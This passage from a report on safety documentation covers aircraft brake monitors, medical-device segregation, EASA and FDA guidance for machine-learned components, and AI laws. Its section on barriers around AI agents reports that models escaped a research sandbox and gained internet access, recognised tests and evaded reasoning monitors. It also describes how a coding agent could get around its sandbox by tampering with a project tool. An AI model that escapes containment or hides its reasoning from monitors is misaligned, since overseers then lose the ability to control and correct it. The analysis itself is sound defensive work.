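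Another common pattern is a simple monitor that guards a complex function. Suppose the brake computer also prevents skidding by adjusting the pressure many times a second. It would be hard to show that its program can never apply the brakes when the pedal is up. A monitor could have the single rule of closing the supply valve if there is pressure in the brakes while the pedal is up, and engineers can check that rule exhaustively. AECL's added circuit worked similarly. It measured the radiation and did not depend on why the software had turned on the beam.

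DO-178C lets the maker develop the complex function to a lower level if the monitor meets the level required for the hazard, detects the relevant failures and is independent of the function it guards. But the monitor covers only one hazard. It doesn't help if the brakes fail to come on at landing, so the anti-skid program must still meet the level required for that hazard.

The documentation should also cover the monitor's own failures. If the monitor uses the same pedal sensor as the brake computer, a sensor stuck at "pressed" will give both the same wrong reading, so the monitor should have its own sensor. If the monitor closes the valve by mistake during a landing, it creates the hazard of an aircraft that cannot stop. It can also break without anyone noticing, because it does not act during a normal flight.

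The third problem depends on how often the monitor is tested. Suppose that a hardware fault applies the brakes once in 100,000 flight hours, and that the monitor breaks equally often. If an automatic test checks the monitor every 10 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for five hours on average, so the monitor is out of action about 0.005% of the time. The two failures then coincide about once in two billion hours, which is within the limit of once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure. If mechanics test the monitor only every 1,000 hours, the failures coincide about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the limit. The test interval is therefore part of the safety architecture, even though it appears in a maintenance manual and not on a circuit diagram.

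### Segregation in medical devices

Under IEC 62304, every part of a program has the safety class of the whole by default. An infusion pump's dose calculation is Class C, so the routine that prints usage reports for the hospital's accounts department is also Class C. The manufacturer can put the report routine in a lower class only if it documents the reason, including how segregation (the standard's term for separating software items) stops the routine from affecting the dose.

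The standard's example is to run the two parts on different processors that share no resources. Since the 2015 amendment, makers may use other methods if they can show the segregation works. For Class C software, they must also identify any segregation needed to control a risk.

A pump maker might run the reports on their own processor, with a one-way link that carries the dose history out of the pump. Three years later, the accounts department asks to correct patients' names from its own screen, and a programmer makes the link two-way. That change alone lets a fault in the reports reach the part of the pump that controls the dose. If the interface record had stated that nothing may pass back into the pump, and why, the programmer would have had a reason not to make the change.

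Segregation also affects which safeguards the maker can count. When choosing a program's safety class, the maker has to assume that the program fails. If the keypad delay and the drug limits described earlier both run in that program, neither can lower its class. A separate processor that measures the flow and stops the motor could, because it is outside the failed software. AECL used similar reasoning in its later analysis of the Therac-25.

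### Barriers around an AI model

AI developers also use barriers, and the same five checks apply. The table covers an AI agent that writes and runs code on an employee's computer. A sandbox restricts what a program can access while it runs.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | How it can fail | What it may share with other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model attempts something harmful | The model behaves well in tests but badly in an unfamiliar situation | Training data and methods, if filters or monitors use a related model |
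| Input and output filters | Harmful requests reach the model, or harmful answers reach the user | Unusual wording gets past the filter, or the filter blocks harmless work | Blind spots, if the filter is a related model |
| Sandbox | The agent reaches forbidden files or networks | A mistake in the settings leaves a way out, or a permitted action causes harm | Servers and administrators, if the monitors run on the same system |
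| Monitoring | Harm continues after the first signs of trouble | The monitor misses the signs, or the alert comes too late | The model's written reasoning, if testers also use it to judge the model's intentions |
| Human approval | The agent takes a step that a person would recognise as harmful | People approve requests out of habit or do not understand them | The model's own description of what it is about to do |

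OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's protections into four layers: model alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Human approval is not a separate layer. SC Media reported that blocking can mean stopping an answer, sending the request to a safer or less capable model, or referring the user for enforcement, which involves both automated and human review.

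OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, the model needs wider access, and alignment and other controls matter more.

OpenAI describes some components in detail. It trains frontier models with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter isolates the whole cluster. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which tests the containment against the abilities it has to withstand.

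OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, about its coding agent, Codex, gives the best account of an interface. One built-in setting lets the agent change files in the project folder and read most other files on the computer, but gives it no network access. OpenAI explains that programming tools need files from all over the machine, so the agent may also be able to read passwords for other services. The agent could also get around the sandbox by tampering with a tool installed in the project folder, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to help prevent this.

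This example shows why the author should list barriers for each hazard. The agent has four layers of protection, but the sandbox does not stop this attack, so a reader should not count the sandbox here. OpenAI arranges its account by stage of development, which helps explain why the balance between layers changes. A table of hazards would show more directly where only one or two layers protect against a serious harm.

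OpenAI's *Control Room* documents at least one failure mode very clearly. It describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself goes down. This is a good design for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and money. Stopping is not a safe default for the brake monitor, because cutting off the brakes at the wrong moment could cause an accident.

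But the 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to stop the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. On those targets, about an hour could pass between the first sign of a serious problem and the stop. An architecture description should give the total time from first sign to stop and compare it with how quickly the model could do damage.

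OpenAI also checks for failures in its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first screen that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer and then a more thorough investigation. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screen for further review. If that review found five problems, the screen probably missed about 100 in all. The estimate leaves out problems that the reviewer also misses, so it is less reliable if the screen and the reviewer tend to miss the same ones. Activity from frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex goes straight to the reviewer.

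The hardest item on the checklist is whether the layers fail together. OpenAI's account addresses this in principle, since the company uses several layers so that others can help if one fails. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone after AI agents in a research environment got past their restrictions in July 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that another model gained limited internet access in September, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

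Some possible shared causes of failure lie in the model itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising tests can make the evidence for a model's alignment less reliable, and hiding its reasoning weakens monitoring. If both abilities grow with capability, one cause could weaken two layers. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, which could give the sandbox and the agent inside it similar blind spots.

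OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Recognising a test therefore does not always make a model look safer than it is, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, and evidence that safety layers are independent would be a valuable part of it. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by simulating the July incident, and found that its strengthened monitoring detected suspicious behaviour. This is the right kind of test because it checks one layer after another has failed, but it covers only one incident, which the company already knew about. Its models'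 continual attempts to escape the sandbox could supply many more cases. For each attempt, OpenAI could record which layers caught it and which did not, and count the attempts that got past two or more.

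## Documenting a machine-learned component

DO-178C and IEC 62304 assume that people wrote the program, so an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement it implements. Most of a machine-learned component's behaviour comes from training examples, so the developer needs different records.

A hypothetical landing aid for an airliner films the approach with a camera in the nose and uses a program to outline the runway on the pilot's screen. Nobody can write down exactly what a runway looks like in rain or low sun, so its developer collects 100,000 pictures, pays people to mark the runway in each one, and trains a neural network on them. The network multiplies the brightness of the pixels by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an outline. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network's outlines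 are close to the marked ones.

### Where the trail breaks

In the brake software described earlier, the number 300 was in the code because a requirement called for a three-second wait. Nobody can trace one of the network's weights, say −0.173, to a requirement in this way. The weight affects the outline in nearly every picture, and training set its value in response to all 100,000 examples. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, count this lack of traceability among the main obstacles to approving such systems.

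The company can still link a requirement to the network as a whole and to the tests. But if the network fails in rain, a link to a file of ten million weights does not help an engineer find the fault or a reviewer find behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, the network might also outline a straight canal, but it has no separate routine for canals that someone could notice and delete.

Code coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs the network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% coverage, and this would be true even if the weights were still random.

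A written requirement might state that the system must find the runway, but the labelled training images determine what counts as runway. If some labellers include the paved strip before the landing threshold and others leave it out, the network will probably put the edge somewhere in between, even though the written requirement was clear. If no image shows snow, nobody has specified what the system should do in snow. A wrong label therefore does the same kind of damage as a wrong requirement. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concluded that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

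Much of the older approach still applies. Safety engineers still work out what happens if the outline is wrong, and programmers can still follow DO-178C when developing the code that runs the network. The new records cover what falls between these two activities.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its replacement "learning assurance". The developer carries out planned work to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough, generalises and is robust. A model generalises if it works on inputs that were not in its training data. It is robust if it still works despite small disturbances, such as noise in a picture. EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets out the details for systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

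Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA extends this into a W, which runs down from requirements to data and training, up to a check of the trained model, down again to putting the model on the aircraft's computer, and up through the final tests. The table shows the main records for the landing aid.

| Record | Example for the landing aid |
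|---|---|
| Learning assurance plan | How the company will meet each of EASA's objectives |
| Operational design domain | Daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, paved runways, limits on blur and brightness |
| Data quality requirements | How accurately people must mark the runway's edges, and where pictures may come from |
| Data management records | Where each picture came from, what engineers did to it, and which data set it is in |
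| Training records | The network's design, the settings, the software, and the data behind each version |
| Evidence of generalisation | Results on landings that played no part in training |
| Verification of the deployed model | The same tests on the aircraft's own computer |

**The operational design domain** is the stated conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system, which may be wider. For example, the airliner can land at night using other equipment, while the camera works only by day. The developer must also add conditions that affect the camera but not the pilot, such as blur from vibration. Some limits depend on others, since the camera needs clearer air to find a runway farther away. A range is occasionally wider than the system needs, because training on pictures from 6 kilometres away may improve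 the results at 5.

The requirements must also include monitoring these limits in flight and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Without this monitoring, the program may draw an outline with high confidence on an image that shows only fog.

It is hard to know which conditions to list. The company will think of visibility and the height of the sun, but the network may depend on something nobody considered, such as wet tarmac. EASA expects experts to review the list. Developers have no further guidance on defining these domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method.

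**Data requirements** cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution and format, how people label it, and how the company protects it from corruption. They also require the data to be complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Six conditions with five ranges each give 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations. The 100,000 pictures would average about six per combination, but most flights take place in ordinary weather, so many combinations would have none. Two more conditions would raise the total to 390,625 combinations, almost four times the number of pictures.

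No company can fill such a table for everything that might matter, and EASA considers it impossible to codify every possible background in a picture. Drawing on MLEAP, a European research project, EASA expects developers to combine several methods and, in most cases, rely heavily on expert judgement. The record should therefore show which combinations are empty and why the experts accepted those gaps.

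Representative data contain each condition in the proportion found in service, which can conflict with completeness. If one landing in 500 has the sun directly behind the runway, a representative set of 100,000 pictures would contain only 200 of them. The developer may want thousands for training, but then has to correct for the extra ones when estimating how often the system will fail in service. EASA also wants developers to set the criteria for choosing a statistical check before they use it, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the data look good.

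**Data management** covers what engineers do to the pictures between capture and training. They may remove outliers, fill in missing values or create extra examples by rotating and flipping pictures. Each of these steps can change the specification. Flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. If engineers discard every picture with raindrops on the lens, they have in effect decided that the system need not work with a wet lens. EASA treats requirements that arise this way like the derived requirements in DO-178C, and the developer must pass them back to the safety engineers.

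The developer then divides the data into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights, use the validation set to compare versions during development, and hold back the test set to check the result. The sets should be independent, although EASA suggests it could tolerate some overlap where a failure would do little harm. If the developer assigns pictures to the sets at random, the network will train on near-copies of the test pictures, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Assigning each landing, or better still each airport, to a single set avoids this.

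Training records should let an auditor trace the delivered model back through its training to the raw data. An engineer who finds that one airport's pictures were labelled incorrectly can then tell which versions of the model used them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also expects the developer to identify the computers and software used for training, and to qualify these tools if it relies on them as evidence of safety.

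The reasons for design choices are harder to record. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a review of 329 publications on AI safety assurance, which found that developers seldom justify a model's architecture and settings in a way that regulators would accept. Engineers often choose a setting because it scored best on the validation set. That is a legitimate reason, but the record should include how many other settings they tried, since the best of 500 may have scored highest partly by luck.

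Evidence of generalisation has to include a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. If the network fails on 100 of 10,000 independent test pictures, or 1%, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.2%. If there were no failures, the limit would be roughly three divided by the number of tests, or about 0.03%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 pictures came from ten landings, they are closer to ten tests than to 10,000. Ten landings without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 26% of landings. The figures also assume that the test landings resemble those in service. Developers can supplement these statistics with theoretical analysis and tests on deliberately altered pictures.

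Developers must verify the **deployed model** as well as the trained one, because the two differ slightly. The aircraft's computer has less memory, so engineers may round each weight to fewer digits. If the program outlines a runway only when its confidence is at least 0.5, rounding could lower that confidence from 0.503 to 0.498 and make the outline disappear from the screen. The developer must document every change made for deployment and show that it doesn't make the model's behaviour worse. EASA's process uses the test set on both the trained model and the deployed one. Comparing only the average scores could miss a case in which rounding corrected the results for 20 pictures and introduced errors in 20 others, so the developer should also record each picture on which the two versions disagree.

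EASA also requires explanations for engineers and users, and in-flight data recording for monitoring and accident investigation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that even with these records, EASA will initially consider only components below Levels A and B that are trained in advance on labelled examples. A landing aid whose errors could cause a catastrophe would therefore not qualify.

### From guidance to rules

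The concept paper is not binding, but EASA has used it to set conditions for individual projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes a move towards formal rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for the same two kinds of system as the concept paper. It includes both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which does not.

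These specifications are generic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation, so the maker of the landing aid would need both. In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and systems that work with little or no human involvement. The comment period closed on 12 August.

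Developers also need an industry standard that shows how to meet such rules, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain what the draft adds.

The central idea is the "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Developers treat it as a single unit between the system and its ordinary software. For the landing aid, it would include the network and the routine that crops and brightens each picture. This boundary is sensible because a fault in the cropping can ruin the outline even if the network is perfect. The draft also sets objectives for the data, training and verification, with stricter demands where a failure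 would do more harm. Developers cannot confirm that the implemented model still matches the trained one by testing each piece of software separately, so they must check this at the level of the whole constituent or above.

The first issue leaves out a good deal:

- software at Levels A and B
- models that continue to learn in service
- unsupervised and reinforcement learning
- information security
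- human factors

EASA's proposed rules cover unsupervised learning, so a company using it could be subject to the rules without having a standard that covers it. Leaving out human factors also matters for the landing aid, because a pilot may trust a neat outline more than the view through the window.

The slides also state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This fits aviation's usual approach, but "correct" must mean that the model's errors stay within the permitted rate. The system's designers must then deal with the remaining errors. A second copy of the network would not help, because it would make the same mistake on the same picture.

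In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due by 31 December. The committee had received about 1,800 comments on its first American ballot, which closed in April 2025, and had missed a publication target of June 2026. Separate reports on human factors and security were also due by 31 December, while the supporting information and worked examples were due in June 2027. The first companies to use the standard may therefore not have the examples.

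According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for six properties of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error on new data
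- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

There is a good case for the FAA's position. DO-178C also relies on process, but its process has been used for decades and learning assurance has not. But tests of the finished model are only as good as the test data, and the quality of those data depends on the process, so a developer needs evidence from both the process and the tests.

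The FAA has already agreed on a way to show compliance for one small case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced an algorithm with a compact neural network that needs much less computing power. The function is Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA recorded the agreement after Collins documented the network's design and intended conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to document because the older algorithm could presumably supply as many correct answers as Collins needed. For the landing aid, people have to mark the runway in every picture.

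### AMLAS: adding the argument

EASA's objectives, like those of DO-178C, specify what developers must show but leave most of the overall argument unstated. The University of York's AMLAS method requires developers to write that argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, and ED-324's drafters drew on it. Each of the six AMLAS stages has activities, records and a Goal Structuring Notation template for part of the safety argument. The table applies these stages to the program that flags collapsed lungs.

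| Stage | What the developer does | Example from the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Takes the safety requirements for the whole system and works out which ones fall to the learned component | Missed patients must wait at most 30 minutes longer than before. The learned component has to limit how many it misses, and the list software has to limit the wait. |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Flag at least 85% of collapsed lungs, including in patients X-rayed lying down |
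| 3. Data management | Sets requirements for relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, then collects the data and justifies any gaps | X-rays from each type of scanner, with two radiologists agreeing on each diagnosis |
| 4. Model learning | Trains and tests candidate models, and logs the choices and reasons | A record of the designs tried and why the team kept one |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen | X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data |
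| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests it in the system and plans for its errors | A test with the hospital's own scanners, and a log of wrong flags |

The AMLAS stages overlap with EASA's records, and a company could use much of the same evidence for both. AMLAS puts more emphasis on the reasons for each step. In stage 2, for example, the developer must argue that 85% is the right requirement for protecting patients. Otherwise, a company could collect good data and pass every test at 85% without explaining why missing 15% is acceptable.

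The first stage could also have exposed the delay that the hospital's original argument overlooked, which came from the reading list, not the network. But AMLAS, like DO-178C, relies on a separate safety process to supply the right system requirements.

AMLAS still requires judgement, because its argument templates contain claims such as "the data are sufficient" and the developer has to decide what would make them true.

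### The FDA's draft and its model card

American device makers already have to describe their software, hazards and tests. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft dated 7 January 2025, proposes further documentation for devices that contain AI. It has separate sections on data management, model design and development, validation, and monitoring of the device's performance in use. The FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across relevant groups, such as those defined by age, sex and ethnicity.

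The draft includes an example of a model card, a short, structured summary of a model for readers who did not build it. A second example shows a card inside the public summary of a submission, where the regulator, doctors, and buyers could all read it. A useful card for the X-ray program would identify the version and intended use, describe the X-rays used for training and testing, give results for different groups of patients, and list known weaknesses.

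Results for separate groups matter because an average can hide a serious fault. The BriefCase test described earlier included 139 patients with collapsed lungs, of whom the program missed eight. Suppose 16 of these patients had been lying down, and all eight misses were among them. The program would still have detected 94% of cases overall, but only half of those in patients lying down.

Small groups also give imprecise results. If a program finds 18 of 20 collapsed lungs in one group, its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A card should show the number of patients beside every result, because the percentage alone would suggest far more certainty than the test provides.

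A common format would make cards easier to compare. The *Extended Outline* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency, proposes a standard for documenting data sets and models, with templates for each, but it is still an early outline. Public summaries also have a different purpose from the records EASA wants. A card might list five hospitals as the source of the training data, but an engineer tracing a fault needs to know which X-rays came from which hospital and who labelled them.

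The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft, which its website still marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list. The FDA had already finalised separate guidance on predetermined change control plans in August 2025.

The final version may also differ from the draft. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) reported that the FDA's commissioner planned to eliminate at least half of its guidance documents on software and digital health and introduce a new AI framework with less regulation and more emphasis on monitoring after sale. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, but only to request comments. The draft is not binding, but makers can follow it now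 as a reasonable guide to what reviewers want to know.

### What recalls show about missing validation

Many AI-enabled devices reach the American market through 510(k) submissions, which usually do not require a clinical trial. According to the FDA's draft, an AI device can count as equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use, raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and meets the other legal requirements. A maker might therefore test a program on stored X-rays without studying what happens when doctors use it on patients.

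*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, looked for signs that this causes problems. The researchers matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records, and used public documents to check what clinical validation the makers had reported.

Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by functions that were delayed or lost. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

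The results are consistent with makers releasing some devices before finding the faults that hospital use would reveal. A clinical study could catch measurement errors that appear within the first few months. But the study of recalls was observational, and the difference between public and private companies may have another explanation. Large companies probably sell more units to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. A device that hardly anyone uses may never be recalled, however bad it is. The study counted recalls per device, not per patient, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

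The timing of the recalls is also hard to interpret because many AI devices were new when the study ended. A device authorised in January 2024 had been on the market for less than a year, so any recall it had had to be early. This would increase the share of early recalls even if new devices were no more prone to them than old ones.

A recall of an AI-enabled device may not involve its AI. The FDA's list of these devices includes scanners with a learned feature, and the fault may be in a cable or in conventional code. Conversely, a network that misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients may cause harm for years without a recall, because each miss looks like an ordinary diagnostic error.

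The study is therefore a good reason to ask for clinical validation, but it does not show how many recalls validation would prevent. To estimate that number, researchers would need to compare fault rates per patient examined in similar devices with and without validation. They would also need reliable records of what each maker tested. A model card could supply those records if it stated whether anyone had tested the device in a clinic, and on how many patients.

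## What AI laws and standards require in writing

EASA's and the FDA's documents on machine learning are guidance or proposals, so companies do not yet have to follow them. But the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to write certain safety documents.

These laws differ in how much a developer has to prove. Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under a disclosure rule, the company must tell the public that it runs such tests and summarise the results. Under a records rule, it must keep the procedures and results so an inspector can check them. Under a rule that requires an argument, it must also explain why the results mean the risk is low enough.

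| Rule | Who writes, and for whom | When | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk AI system, for regulators and notified bodies | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Records |
| EU Code of Practice: framework | Developer of the most advanced general-purpose models, for the EU's AI Office | Before the first release, with a yearly review | Argument for the company's risk limits |
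| EU Code of Practice: model report | The same developer, for the AI Office | Before each model's release | Argument that the model's risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer, for the public and a state office | Since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, for the public and a state office | From January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developer, for the public, state offices and an auditor | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure, plus an outside check |
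| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Any organisation that develops or uses AI, usually for a certification auditor | Before certification and continuously afterwards | Records |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Maker of an autonomous product, for an independent assessor | Before deployment and throughout the product's life | Argument |

### The EU's technical file

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep the documentation up to date. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and Annex I lists the product laws.

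The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine items for this file. The table applies them to the program that flags collapsed lungs. This program would probably be high-risk because EU law requires a notified body to review most diagnostic software.

| Item | What it covers | Example for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, connections to other systems, user interface, instructions | Version 2.1, for frontal chest X-rays of adults, connected to the hospital's reading list |
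| 2. Development | Methods, design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Where the training X-rays came from, who labelled them, and test reports with dates and signatures |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | A lower detection rate in patients lying down, and longer waits for unflagged patients |
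| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures suit the system | Why the maker reports the share of collapsed lungs detected |
| 5. Risk management | How the provider finds and reduces risks | The process that the maker follows under ISO 14971 |
| 6. Changes | What the provider has changed over the system's life | The differences between versions 2.0 and 2.1 |
| 7. Standards | Official European standards applied, or the solutions used instead | A list of standards, with the parts that the maker followed |
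| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the provider's formal statement that the system complies | The statement for version 2.1 |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will evaluate performance in use | A plan for collecting missed cases from hospitals |

Most of these items require only records, but a few also require the provider to give reasons. Item 2 requires the rationale and assumptions behind the main design choices, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. Item 4 can expose a misleading test result. If one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure.

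The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including that the provider judges the residual risk acceptable. But Annex IV has no item for an overall argument connecting the tests, the limits and the risks. A provider could complete all nine items and still leave the reviewer to work out why the system is safe enough. DO-178C similarly leaves this to the reviewer.

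Providers of regulated products write a single file covering both the AI Act and the product law. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late, but that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

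A system already on sale before the rules start to apply to it comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the maker of the X-ray program launches it in July 2028, the maker may never need an Annex IV file, while a competitor launching that September would need one immediately. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

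The requirements for products could also shrink. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements, including technical documentation, can be limited there. This could apply to medical devices. The Act leaves civil aviation almost entirely to aviation law, so the maker of the runway landing aid would follow EASA's rules instead of Annex IV.

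### The Code of Practice: a framework and a report

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most advanced models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026.

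The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Each company must write two main documents.

The framework explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company explains why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, which safeguards each tier requires, and when it expects its model to reach the next tier. It also records who is responsible for managing the risks.

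The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It has to give notice once it knows it is developing such a model, so the four-week deadline may fall before the final tests, which makes it harder to fit the limits to the results. The company can still change its limits later, but it has to record how and why.

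The **model report** applies the framework to a particular model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must normally have it by the time the model goes on sale. It must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company built it and how it is meant to behave, including the standing instructions it receives before each conversation
- the reasons for going ahead
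- estimates of each risk, with and without safeguards
- all relevant test results, how the company obtained them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- plans for developing the model over the next six months
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none

Besides reporting its tests, the company must provide a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable enough to go ahead, including its safety margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

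Suppose the framework sets the threshold for the next biological-risk tier at 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a new model scores 41%. A list of tests would include only the score, but in the model report the company must also explain why a nine-point margin is enough. It might point out that better prompting raised its previous model's score by six points in the months after release, and that the same gain would bring the new model to 47%, still below the threshold. A reviewer can then object that one earlier model is weak evidence. The company might also state that the justification would fail if the model gained access to a library of laboratory methods. This condition is a defeater, and the company would have to update the report if it occurred.

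The Code lets a company send its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, including its justification. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion for up to three weeks with little of the evidence needed to check it.

The required argument also falls short of a safety case. The company does not have to break its conclusion into claims or link each claim to evidence. It may express a risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". It chooses its own limits and does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

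The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, and can ask for further records for at least ten years. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### California, New York and Illinois

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of the first of three similar state laws. The final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, follows it closely. Both laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model trained with less computing power would fall outside the definition, however capable it was. California's Department of Technology must therefore consider each year, starting by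 January 2027, whether the definitions need updating.

These developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the review before release, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, and the risks from using models inside the company. When releasing a model, they must also publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as this report. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially to a state office, normally every three months.

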